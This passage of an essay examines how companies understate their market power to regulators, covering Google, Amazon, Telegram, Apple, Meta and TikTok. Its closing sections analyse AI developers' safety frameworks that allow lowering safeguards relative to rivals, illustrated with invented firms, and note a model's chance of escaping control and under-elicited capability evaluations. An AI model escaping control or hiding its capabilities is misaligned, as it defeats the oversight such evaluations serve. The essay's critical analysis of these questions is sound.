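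An e-mail that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained during an investigation of Google in 2012 goes further than the training. After the research firm Comscore put Google's share of the search market too low, Varian wrote, "From an antitrust perspective, I'm happy to see them underestimate our share." Few documents show both knowledge of the larger figure and a reason for preferring the smaller one. But the mistake was Comscore's, and nothing in the e-mail suggests that Google gave the figure to officials as its own. The training slides make the episode look a little worse, because Google used them to tell staff to cite only outside data when describing its position in search to customers. That policy would let staff accurately quote an outside estimate even if the company knew it was too low. The FTC closed the investigation without charges, against its staff's recommendation, but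 there is no sign that Comscore's estimate was the reason.

### The deleted chats

Google told staff in its rules that chats, like e-mail, might end up with regulators, but most chats never did. From 2008, Google deleted messages between employees after 24 hours unless someone switched the setting to "history on". Benjamin Edelman, a longtime critic of the company, traces the practice to a 2008 memo by the Google lawyer Kent Walker. According to Edelman (2025), *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations*, Walker used the memo to warn employees about documents that might be "used against" Google and to announce that the company would keep some chats for less time.

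Deleting old messages is legal, and many companies do it to save money or protect privacy. Once a company expects a lawsuit, however, it must preserve whatever may be relevant. Google's lawyers sent employees a notice telling them to do so during the government's investigation, but left the 24-hour deletion setting in place. The government later filed a list of conversations in which employees had asked each other to switch the history off. 404 Media's *Here’s 22 Examples of Google Employees Trying to Avoid Creating Evidence* quotes one such request, "pls turn off history".

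The Justice Department asked for sanctions in February 2023 in its *Memorandum in Support of the United States’ Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023). Its final requests appear in the slides for its closing statement, *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2024). It wanted the judge to presume that Google had intended to maintain its monopoly, and to stop the company from arguing that an absence of evidence was evidence of absence. That argument could have let Google benefit from every message it deleted.

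Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly but imposed no sanction for the deleted chats. He said he could decide the case without any presumption about them, so the requested sanctions did "not move the needle". His discussion of sanctions takes up three of the judgment's 286 pages, according to BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024), and much of it is harsh. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts* quotes the best-known passage, in which Mehta expressed surprise at how far Google would go to leave no "paper trail" for regulators. He thought the case lacked the blunt messages of earlier antitrust trials because Google had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He added that he was not condoning the deletions and that Google might not be so lucky next time.

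Mehta also criticized a program called "Communicate With Care", which taught employees to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive subjects so that the messages would count as confidential legal advice. Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of records as privileged, then had to produce them after a review found that they weren't. Google denies mishandling evidence. It changed its chat policy in 2023, according to New India Abroad's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*.

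One other judge, James Donato, went further in a case about Google's app store. MediaPost's *Google Faces Sanctions For Failing To Preserve Chats* reported that he found the company "fell strikingly short" of its duty to preserve evidence and planned to sanction it. He later told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and in December 2023 they found against the company. In the advertising technology case, Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports that Leonie Brinkema wrote that Google's misuse of legal privilege "may well be sanctionable". Like Mehta, she imposed no sanction, because she could find Google liable without one.

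The deleted chats are strong evidence that Google's staff wanted to keep things from regulators and courts. But nobody can use them to measure how much Google understated its power, because nobody can compare a deleted message with what the company told the government. Some of the chats probably contained candid remarks about market power, and a great many must have been about everyday matters.

### Choosing the market

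A firm that can't hide its sales can still make its market share look small by defining its market broadly. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and early investor in Facebook, described this tactic in his 2014 book *Zero to One*, in the chapter *All Happy Companies Are Different*. Thiel admires monopolies and thinks that they "lie to protect themselves", usually by exaggerating their competition. His main example is Google, which had about 68 percent of the search market in May 2014. Thiel then supposes that Google is an advertising company and that it sells every search advertisement in the United States. Its share shrinks as he divides those sales by larger and larger markets.

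| Market | Yearly size | Google's share |
|---|---|---|
| US search advertising | $17 billion | 100% |
| Online advertising | $37 billion | 46% |
| All US advertising | $150 billion | 11% |
| All advertising worldwide | $495 billion | 3.4% |

Google can look even smaller if it calls itself a technology company. Its products other than search advertising brought in $2.35 billion in 2012, about 0.24 percent of the $964 billion consumer technology market.

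The 3.4 percent figure understates Google's share even more than Thiel acknowledges, because it divides American sales by a worldwide market. By the chapter's own figures, Google took in $50 billion in 2012, 95 percent of it from search advertising. That is about $47.5 billion, or nearly 10 percent of the world's advertising. Using a wider market lowers the share from 68 percent to about 10, and leaving out foreign sales lowers it to 3.4. The choice of market is debatable, since an advertiser can spend the same money on television. But leaving out foreign sales creates a mismatch, which an official will catch by checking that both figures cover the same countries.

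Small firms, by contrast, have an incentive to look large. Thiel imagines someone who plans to open the only British restaurant in Palo Alto and reasons that it will own the entire market. So a company may define its market too narrowly to look large, or too widely to look small.

Courts define a market by asking what customers would switch to. In the search case, Google proposed a market based on types of query, in which it would have competed with specialized sites as well as other search engines. Judge Mehta rejected this and found that Google had monopoly power in a market for general search services. But he accepted part of the company's case on advertising. He found a monopoly in text advertisements on general search engines, but not in the wider search advertising market that includes them. He reached both conclusions after hearing experts from each side, which shows that the choice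 of market can affect the outcome even when no one is misled.

Amazon chose all retail as the market when it described its size to Congress. On July 29, 2020, its founder, Jeff Bezos, told a House antitrust subcommittee that Amazon had less than 1 percent of the $25 trillion global retail market and less than 4 percent of US retail (Rev, *Jeff Bezos Opening Statement Transcript Antitrust Hearing July 29*). A Fortune commentary published that morning put Amazon's share of US online retail at about 40 percent (Zucker 2020, *Three questions lawmakers should ask Amazon’s Jeff Bezos*).

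The two American figures are nearly consistent. The Census Bureau estimated that online sales were 11 percent of US retail in 2019, and 40 percent of 11 percent is 4.4 percent. The remaining difference could easily come from how each source defined retail or treated sales by independent merchants on Amazon's site. Bezos's number wasn't false, but he left out the one that best described Amazon's power over online shoppers and the merchants who need to reach them. PolitiFact's fact-check, Venezky (2020), *Bezos’ statistics ignore Amazon’s monopoly of U.S. e-commerce*, made this complaint.

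Amazon has a serious defense for counting physical shops as competitors, since someone who needs a kettle can buy it in a shop, and large chains sell the same kettle in shops and online. PYMNTS's *Bezos To Testify That Amazon Competes In ‘Strikingly Large’ Worldwide Retail Market* quotes Bezos's written testimony that, unlike winner-take-all industries, retail has "room" for "many winners". Amazon had also been consistent. A year earlier, its competition lawyer opened his testimony to the same subcommittee with a section on the company's role in global retail (Sutton, 2019, *Statement of Nate Sutton*).

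Neither the legislators nor the FTC was obviously misled. Newspapers had reported the larger share, and when the FTC sued Amazon in September 2023, it alleged a monopoly over "online superstores", a market narrower than online shopping, rather than over retail as a whole.

### Counting users in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on platforms that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess the risks they create for society, and the European Commission supervises them directly. Platforms count their own users and publish the result every six months, so a company just below 45 million has an incentive to count carefully and perhaps to understate its total.

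The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion for EU tech rules* (2024). With 10 percent more users, it would have crossed the threshold for those rules. A spokesperson confirmed that Telegram was below the threshold, but the Commission began looking into how the company counted users, according to Silicon UK's *EU Eyes Telegram User Numbers As It Nears Regulatory Threshold*.

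When the next figure was due in August, Telegram wrote only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users. By then, the Commission's research department was trying to establish the true number. The headline of Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation* overstates the article, which says officials were looking into whether Telegram had lied. The vague wording is still suspicious, because if Telegram's count had fallen well below 41 million, the company would have gained by publishing it and had no rival or attacker to fear from doing so.

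The dispute was partly about what to count. The DSA's rules for platforms cover Telegram's public channels but not its private messages. Knobloch reports in *EU examines stricter classification of Telegram* that EU officials were discussing with the company how to define the service. Telegram could have far more than 45 million users in Europe and still correctly say that fewer than 45 million use the parts that count. Via Baltica's *Estonia* reports that Estonia's justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, has said an independent count puts Telegram clearly over the threshold.

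The Commission has never publicly accepted or rejected Telegram's figure. In February 2025, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament only that the Commission had not designated Telegram, which left the company under Belgian supervision (*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, 2025). Telegram was still not on the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* when the Commission updated it on November 6, 2026. In January 2026, the Commission designated WhatsApp, a similar service, because its public Channels had reached the threshold (European Commission, *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026).

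The same list shows what happened in other disputes over numbers:

- Pornhub's owner had published a figure well below the threshold. The Commission made its own determination, put the site above 45 million and designated it in December 2023.
- It designated Stripchat, another pornography site, on the same day. In May 2025 it ended that designation, and it now puts the site below 45 million.
- Zalando, a German fashion retailer, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business but only 26.8 million for third-party content. It argued that only customers of its outside sellers should count. The Commission designated it anyway, and the EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025.

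Most services on the list reported large numbers. XNXX reported 45 million and the gaming platform Roblox reported 46.6 million, so a slightly lower count would have kept either of them off the list. If companies routinely trimmed their figures, fewer of them would probably land just above the threshold.

OpenAI also openly reported ChatGPT's size. In October 2025, it said ChatGPT had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* (2026). The European Commission had difficulty classifying ChatGPT because the Digital Services Act has no category for chatbots. It eventually designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

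### Apple's three browsers

Another European law, the Digital Markets Act, imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services many businesses need to reach customers. The law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. A company can also report lower user numbers under this law by counting one service as several. Suppose 55 million people use a browser each month: 40 million on phones, 20 million on tablets and 15 million on computers, with some using more than one device. The browser exceeds the 45 million threshold if the company counts it as one product, but not if it counts the phone, tablet and computer versions separately.

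Apple told the European Commission that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version was large enough to be covered by the Digital Markets Act. The versions do run on different operating systems and have somewhat different features, but the Commission found that people use them for the same purpose, and pointed to Apple's own advertising slogan, "Same Safari. Different device." It designated Safari as a single service in September 2023. Apple made a similar argument unsuccessfully about its App Store.

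Apple had more success with iMessage. It conceded that the messaging service exceeded the numerical thresholds but argued that businesses didn't depend on it to reach customers. After a five-month investigation, the Commission agreed in February 2024 and left iMessage out. At the same time, it accepted Microsoft's arguments about the Bing search engine, the Edge browser and its advertising service. In September 2023 it had accepted similar arguments from Google about Gmail, Microsoft about Outlook.com and Samsung about its browser.

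The decision not to designate Apple's messaging service was valuable to Apple, because a designated messaging service has to work with rival services that ask for it. But Apple's conduct doesn't meet the definition of understatement, since the Commission had the user numbers and Apple argued openly about how to interpret them.

### Keeping quiet

There is little evidence for the claim, sometimes made, that Microsoft escaped the political attack on large technology companies by avoiding attention. The subcommittee that questioned Bezos also questioned the heads of Apple, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Facebook that day. The witness list in the Benton Institute's *Examining the Dominance of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, and Google* (2020) includes no one from Microsoft, although the company's market value was then higher than Alphabet's or Facebook's.

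But the subcommittee chose its witnesses, and the title of its hearing named the four companies it was investigating. Microsoft had been through an antitrust trial two decades earlier, and much of its business was selling to other companies, which voters notice less than social media. It also wasn't especially quiet, since its president was publicly urging regulators to examine app stores. A company doesn't understate its size just because nobody asks about it. The reserves that the SEC criticized in 2002 don't prove much either, since the SEC cited no political motive.

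In July 2022, Gizmodo published leaked public relations guidance for staff at TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese group ByteDance. One line reads, "Downplay the parent company ByteDance, downplay the China association, downplay AI." Written requests to play down a technology as well as an owner are rare. However, this one seems to be about the company's image, and TikTok's recommendation system was already public knowledge.

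TikTok's usual answer to questions about China was that its app wasn't available there and that it stored American users' data elsewhere. Both statements were accurate but incomplete. BuzzFeed News had reported a month earlier, from recordings of internal meetings, that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed that data. TikTok then confirmed to senators that employees in China could access it under security controls. The recordings are better evidence of understatement than the guidance, which told spokespeople what to emphasize to journalists and the public. Changing the emphasis didn't stop Congress from passing a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law the following January.

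### Grading the cases

The cases do unevenly on the three tests for strategic understatement: knowledge, a gap and a motive.

| Case | Knowledge | Gap | Motive | Benefit to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's language rules | Strong | Small for its share, unknown for its intentions | Strong, mixed with ordinary legal caution | None shown |
| Google's deleted chats | Likely | Unknown, because the messages are gone | Strong | No sanction in the search case, but Google lost it |
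| Varian's e-mail on Comscore | Strong | Comscore's error, not Google's statement | Strong | None shown |
| Amazon's retail share | Strong | A narrower share left out, but publicly known | Likely | None shown |
| Telegram's user count | Unknown | Disputed | Plausible | Still undesignated, for reasons not made public |
| Apple's three browsers | Strong | None, since the Commission saw the argument | Strong | None: the Commission refused |
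| Apple's iMessage | Strong | None | Strong | Clear: no designation |
| Microsoft in 2020 | Not applicable | None | Unproven | None shown |
| Microsoft's reserves | Strong | Income both too low and too high | No political motive established | None shown |
| TikTok's guidance | Strong | Clearer in the recordings than in the guidance | Likely | None: Congress acted anyway |

The firms that demonstrably gained did so by arguing openly over legal definitions. Apple kept iMessage out of the gatekeeper rules, Microsoft did the same for Bing and Edge, and Google persuaded Mehta that it had no monopoly over search advertising as a whole. The cases that look most like concealment brought no identifiable benefit. According to the Commission, even Facebook's false answer about WhatsApp did not affect the merger's approval.

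Telegram is the case most likely to change this account. The Commission has not published the result of its technical inquiry into the company's user count. If the inquiry found more than 45 million users, Telegram has avoided the stricter rules for over two years because of a wrong number. If it confirmed Telegram's count, the officials who doubted that count owe the company an apology.

These cases show which methods firms have used to understate their size, but not how many firms use them or how often they succeed. The cases are known because something exposed them. Google's training became public through leaks and lawsuits, TikTok's through a leak, and Amazon's choice of market was easy to criticize because analysts already published its share of online sales. A firm that persuaded a regulator it was too small to bother with would face no trial, and nobody would have a reason to read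 its e-mails. Companies that count their users correctly are also underrepresented, because they rarely make the news.

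## When firms point to their rivals

In 2020, Amazon's founder made the company look small to Congress by defining its market as all of retail. A firm can get a similar effect by directing officials' attention to a competitor. This is harder to judge than a favorable market-share figure, because the competitor may be a real threat. A regulator that ignored every self-interested warning could break up a company whose customers were already leaving.

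Three questions help to separate deflection from useful information:

- Was the claim about the rival true when the firm made it?
- Did the firm believe it? Internal documents are good evidence of this. Spending is better, because companies rarely spend billions of dollars answering a threat they have made up.
- Did the firm disclose its part in the message? Readers can allow for a company's interest only if they know the company is behind what they are reading.

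When a firm makes a true claim about a rival under its own name and believes it, the regulator learns something useful, even if the firm benefits. If the firm spreads the claim secretly, officials still learn something about the rival but may mistake a paid campaign for public opinion. Some true claims are also irrelevant to the regulator's question. For example, even if TikTok harms teenagers, that isn't evidence that Instagram doesn't.

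### Meta's hired critics

In March 2022, the Washington Post reported on emails from Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that Facebook's parent company, Meta, was paying to turn the public against TikTok. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022), which reprinted the story, one of the firm's directors wanted people to hear that Meta was only "the current punching bag" and that "TikTok is the real threat". A colleague wrote that it would be a "bonus point" to work in the message that state attorneys general and members of Congress shouldn't be focusing on the current bills.

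Targeted Victory, a consulting firm working for Meta, hired dozens of public relations firms across the country. It helped place opinion pieces and letters, especially in important congressional districts, and pushed local news stories about dangerous TikTok crazes. In one of these, "devious licks", students vandalized school property. Another, "Slap a Teacher", did not exist on TikTok. An investigation at the podcast network Gimlet traced the first rumors of devious licks to Facebook, which Meta owns, and Insider documented posts showing that the "Slap a Teacher" rumor had started there too.

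The consulting firm wanted its approaches to political reporters to look "hands off", and TheWrap's *Facebook Paid Right-Leaning Consulting Firm to Stoke Public Fears About Rival TikTok* notes that the firm's operatives did not say who they were working for. Meta spokesman Andy Stone defended the campaign, saying that all platforms, including TikTok, should face scrutiny "consistent with their growing success". That standard would also have justified considerable scrutiny of Meta.

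The campaign clearly fails on disclosure. Its record on truth is mixed, because the emails combined reasonable questions about TikTok's corporate ownership with false stories about children. The emails don't show whether anyone at Meta knew where the rumors began.

Facebook had hired firms to attack its rivals before. In 2011, it hired a public relations firm to try to plant stories attacking Google's privacy practices, according to Fortune (2022). In November 2018, the New York Times reported that another firm Facebook used, Definers Public Affairs, had placed negative articles about rivals such as Apple and urged reporters to link a group of Facebook's critics to the billionaire George Soros (summarized in Fortune, 2018). NTK Network, a news site affiliated with Definers, also ran articles accusing Google and Apple of "unsavory business practices", according to The Daily Beast. The site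 had few readers, but other outlets often picked up its stories.

In Facebook's fullest answer, *Elliot Schrage on Definers* (Schrage, 2018), its departing head of communications told staff that the company had hired Definers in 2017 partly because competitors in technology, telecoms and media wanted the government to regulate Facebook. He said the firm had helped to answer unfair criticism and "positively distinguish us from competitors", and denied that Facebook had asked it to create or distribute fake news. Schrage took responsibility for the hiring, and Facebook stopped using the firm. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had not known about the work.

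Some of what Definers spread was true. Soros was funding several members of a coalition called Freedom from Facebook, and Definers gave reporters documents to show that the coalition was not a spontaneous grassroots movement. But probably few readers of NTK Network knew that its affiliate, Definers, was working for Facebook. There is no sign that the campaign lowered officials' estimate of Facebook's power, since the FTC sued the company two years after the story broke.

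### The rival a court believed in

In that lawsuit, the FTC accused Meta of keeping a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and a minor network called MeWe in "personal social networking", which people use to keep up with friends. Meta answered that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. This time it pointed to its rivals openly, as a defendant. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in Meta's favor in November 2025 in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

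To decide who belongs in a market, courts usually ask whether a single company that controlled certain products could profitably raise their price by about 5 percent. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg asked whether such a company could profitably make them about 5 percent worse, for instance by adding advertisements. If enough people would move to TikTok to make the change unprofitable, TikTok is in the market. Nobody had measured this directly, so Boasberg relied on evidence of where people go when an app becomes costly or disappears.

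He thought the best evidence was an experiment by John List, an expert witness for Meta. List tracked how 6,000 people used their phones for four weeks. For the next four, he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, and they cut their time on the apps by about two-thirds. List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of phone time before the payments, because a simple count of where the time went would favor apps that people already used heavily. A ratio well above 1 suggests that people treat the app as a substitute for Facebook or Instagram. For example, an app that used to take up 10 percent of phone time and received 27 percent of the freed time would have a ratio of 2.7.

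| App | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's closest competitor, had a lower ratio than TikTok or YouTube in both groups.

People also spent more time on Meta's apps when TikTok was banned or went offline. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook and 150 percent more on Instagram. In List's comparison group, an average of other countries weighted to match India's usage before the ban, time on Facebook had not changed and time on Instagram had risen only about 25 percent. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58 to 72 percent more than on earlier weekends.

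The evidence that Meta believed its own claim is unusually good. In a May 2020 email, a Meta employee called TikTok "a much bigger threat to our entire family of apps". A year later, the company estimated that TikTok had cut Facebook use by 17 to 26 percent among Facebook users who had downloaded it. Meta then rebuilt Facebook and Instagram around Reels, short videos much like TikTok's, and spent about $4 billion on them in 2024 alone.

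With TikTok and YouTube included, Meta had about 30 percent of the time people spent in the market, far too little for a monopoly. Boasberg admitted that including YouTube was more debatable than including TikTok. The FTC's own expert put Meta's share without YouTube at 54 percent, down from an estimated 58 percent in 2022, and Boasberg held that this would not have been enough either.

The FTC's best reply invoked the Cellophane fallacy, an old problem in antitrust. A monopolist raises its price until customers are about to leave, so anyone who studies them then will find them ready to switch, and the monopolist will appear to have competitors. Boasberg answered that this could not explain why so many people turned to Meta's apps when TikTok was unavailable. He also doubted that Meta's advertisements were driving people away, because Facebook users who saw no advertisements used it only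 7 percent more.

Meta was right about its rivals in 2025, but Boasberg's ruling doesn't establish that it would have been right in 2014. The law the FTC sued under required it to prove that Meta was a monopoly at the time of the ruling. Boasberg accepted that personal social networking might have been a separate market in 2020 or when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp. His 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether to dismiss the case had not mentioned TikTok.

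ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had described the same rivalry with a different emphasis. Boasberg cited its response to the European Commission, among other documents, for the view that TikTok is less useful for keeping up with friends and so a different option from Facebook. An internal TikTok report from 2021, however, called YouTube and Instagram its "most important competitors". Both descriptions can be true, because apps with different purposes can compete for the same free time, but an official who had only the response to the Commission might have missed the competition.

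The FTC announced its appeal on January 20, 2026. Its spokesman pointed to Meta's "staggering market power" in 2020 (Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). Meta told the appeals court in August that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October the FTC was still pressing the court to revive the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

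### Google and the chatbots

Google's claim about its new rivals was partly a forecast. After ruling against Google in the search case, Judge Mehta had to choose remedies. In his September 2025 decision, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia), he wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". No witness at the first trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing made it the central subject.

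Mehta's findings about existing competition helped Google less. Tens of millions of people were using chatbots such as ChatGPT to find information they would once have searched for, but chatbots were "not yet close to replacing" search engines. No existing rival had taken market share from Google, and no new one had entered the market.

Both sides used the chatbots to support their arguments. Google said that AI was highly competitive and that restrictions beyond a ban on exclusive contracts would unfairly hold it back. The government feared that Google would extend its dominance in search to AI. Mehta banned exclusive contracts for Google's Gemini app as well as its search engine, and ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors. But he refused to make Google sell the Chrome browser or stop paying other companies to feature its products.

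Tech Policy Press concluded that Mehta had put heavy emphasis on AI. It's less clear that AI decided the two refusals. In his summary, he justified them by saying that Google had not used Chrome to impose its illegal restraints, and that ending the payments would badly hurt the companies that receive them. AI more clearly contributed to his general caution. He wrote that he had to "gaze into a crystal ball", which was "not exactly a judge's forte".

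Google said the decision confirmed "what we've been saying since this case was filed in 2020", that competition is intense (MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies*). The decision doesn't support that. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Google can't have had it in mind in 2020, and its later arrival doesn't make the earlier claim true. Mehta also found that Google was still the dominant firm in 2025.

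Both sides have appealed. The government wants to keep the monopoly finding but end the payments to Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google wants the court to reverse the finding (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). They jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

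### China as the rival

AI companies often point to a whole country as their rival. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI wrote that America was ahead in AI but that the lead was "not wide and is narrowing". As evidence, it cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable R1 model had alarmed investors that January. OpenAI asked the federal government to spare developers a patchwork of state AI laws and to protect their freedom to train models on copyrighted material.

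Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, wanted to sell more chips in China, but American export controls restricted its sales there. In April 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Washington that China was "not behind" in AI and called Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, one of the world's most formidable technology companies. Withholding Nvidia's chips from China seems less useful if Huawei is a strong competitor.

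Both companies spoke in their own names. Nvidia had also named Huawei as a competitor in its annual report in early 2024, where a false statement could have led investors to sue. That is fair evidence that Nvidia took Huawei seriously, though companies tend to include minor rivals in such lists.

Whether these claims are true depends on what one measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used general benchmark scores to compare the best closed models available to the public with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. METR found that the length of tasks models can handle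 doubles every four months. At that rate, a model three months behind would handle tasks about 60 percent as long as the leader's, and one six and a half months behind would handle tasks about a third as long.

OpenAI's claim that the lead is "not wide" therefore looks reasonable for general ability. Measurements from late 2026 can't show whether the lead has been "narrowing" since March 2025. The gap between released models may also be smaller than the real one, because the leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, though Chinese developers may have some too.

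Computing capacity is far less equal. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but Epoch AI adds that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and that its best ones are less energy-efficient. Huawei is still a serious competitor. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Huang's description of Huawei was defensible as a remark about a capable company, but it would mislead an official who took it to mean that China had nearly as much computing power as the United States. The export controls he was criticizing may account for part of the gap.

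Even an accurate claim about China justifies loosening a rule only if that rule would erase much of America's lead. California's reporting duties take up some staff time, but the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed between models is nearly as long as the three-month lead on general benchmarks. A developer that cited China would have a serious argument against the waiting period, at least if Chinese developers did not have to wait as well, but a poor argument against publishing a safety framework.

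### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Developers also refer to rivals in those frameworks, which set out the safeguards that each dangerous capability requires. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025. At least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they might judge a model's risk partly by comparison with competitors' models.

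Anthropic's and OpenAI's clauses were the most explicit. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer.

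The reasoning rests on marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to existing dangers. Suppose a popular free model will explain how to attack a power grid. A second company that keeps refusing the same request spends money and annoys legitimate engineers, but an attacker can still use the free model.

Williams and colleagues doubt that this often holds. An attacker may not know that the less protected model exists, may find it hard to run, or may get further by using both models together. The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model, so a second company that drops its protections against harmful medical advice exposes a second set of patients. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2 percent. Williams and colleagues remark that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax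 its safety measures on the grounds that a competitor's planes had killed more people.

The company also has to know how capable the other model is and how well its safeguards work. In May 2025, Anthropic could not yet tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed the threshold for stronger protections, and applied them as a precaution. A company knows even less about a rival's model. It may have to rely on the rival's announcements, which may exaggerate what the model can do, while the rival keeps some of its safeguards confidential. The company may therefore overestimate the model's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards, and either error makes lowering its own safeguards look safer than it is.

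Two invented companies, Ardmore and Selwick, show how this can go wrong without anyone lying. Their models are similar, and each blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests. Each company has a clause like OpenAI's and aims to stay one percentage point more protective than the other. But each keeps some safeguards secret, so the other underestimates its protection by two percentage points.

| Decision | Company | Rival's true blocking rate | Company's estimate of it | Company's new rate |
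|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ardmore | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| 2 | Selwick | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| 3 | Ardmore | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| 4 | Selwick | 92% | 90% | 91% |

Suppose each company receives 1,000 dangerous requests a month. At the start, 100 of the 2,000 get through. After ten decisions, Ardmore blocks 86 percent and Selwick 85 percent, so 290 get through. Each company announced every change it made and sincerely believed that it was still the safer of the two. If a regulator asks either company why it relaxed its safeguards, the company can cite its rival.

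OpenAI's promise to stay ahead would keep the rates from falling if companies estimated their rivals' rates accurately. Ardmore would see that Selwick also blocked 95 percent and would have no reason to lower its own rate. In general, a company's new rate equals its rival's true rate, minus the amount by which it underestimates that rate, plus the margin it wants to keep. The rates keep falling whenever the underestimate is larger than the margin.

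## What AI developers knew and what governments were told

Ardmore and Selwick made mistakes because each had to guess at what the other withheld. Officials are in much the same position with real developers. Anthropic conceded this in September 2026 when it introduced *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, writing that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". But enough has become public to compare what developers knew about test results, training compute and incidents with what they disclosed.

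Developers addressed very little of this information to any particular government, and California's summaries of internal risk are confidential. Much of what officials know about a model comes from its developer's public documents, so a misleading public report can mislead officials as easily as it can mislead journalists.

### Safety conclusions without reasons

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes its capability evaluations and a conclusion about whether the model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rarely explain how their results support their conclusions, and that the results are too low because the companies don't draw out the models' best performance.

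In its report on the o3 model, OpenAI gave results for four biology tests. o3 scored so well on one that the test would be of little use for measuring stronger models, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It didn't explain how it would decide that a model had crossed that threshold, or which test result would have changed its conclusion.

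Google DeepMind and Anthropic did no better. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 but not to the smaller Sonnet 4. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable, but a less capable model can still be dangerous.

All of these companies disclosed the scores. Stein-Perlman became alarmed by reading them, and an official with the time and training could have done the same. An official who read only the conclusions would have formed a lower estimate of the models' capabilities.

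Anthropic's omission of a warning about a biology test called LAB-Bench is harder to excuse. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company wrote that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger, because models had become too good at it. Its report on the Claude 4 models neither repeated the warning nor explained why. Anthropic clearly knew of the problem, but so did readers of the earlier report. Stein-Perlman allowed that some unexplained changes of this kind might be justified.

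### One model, two scores

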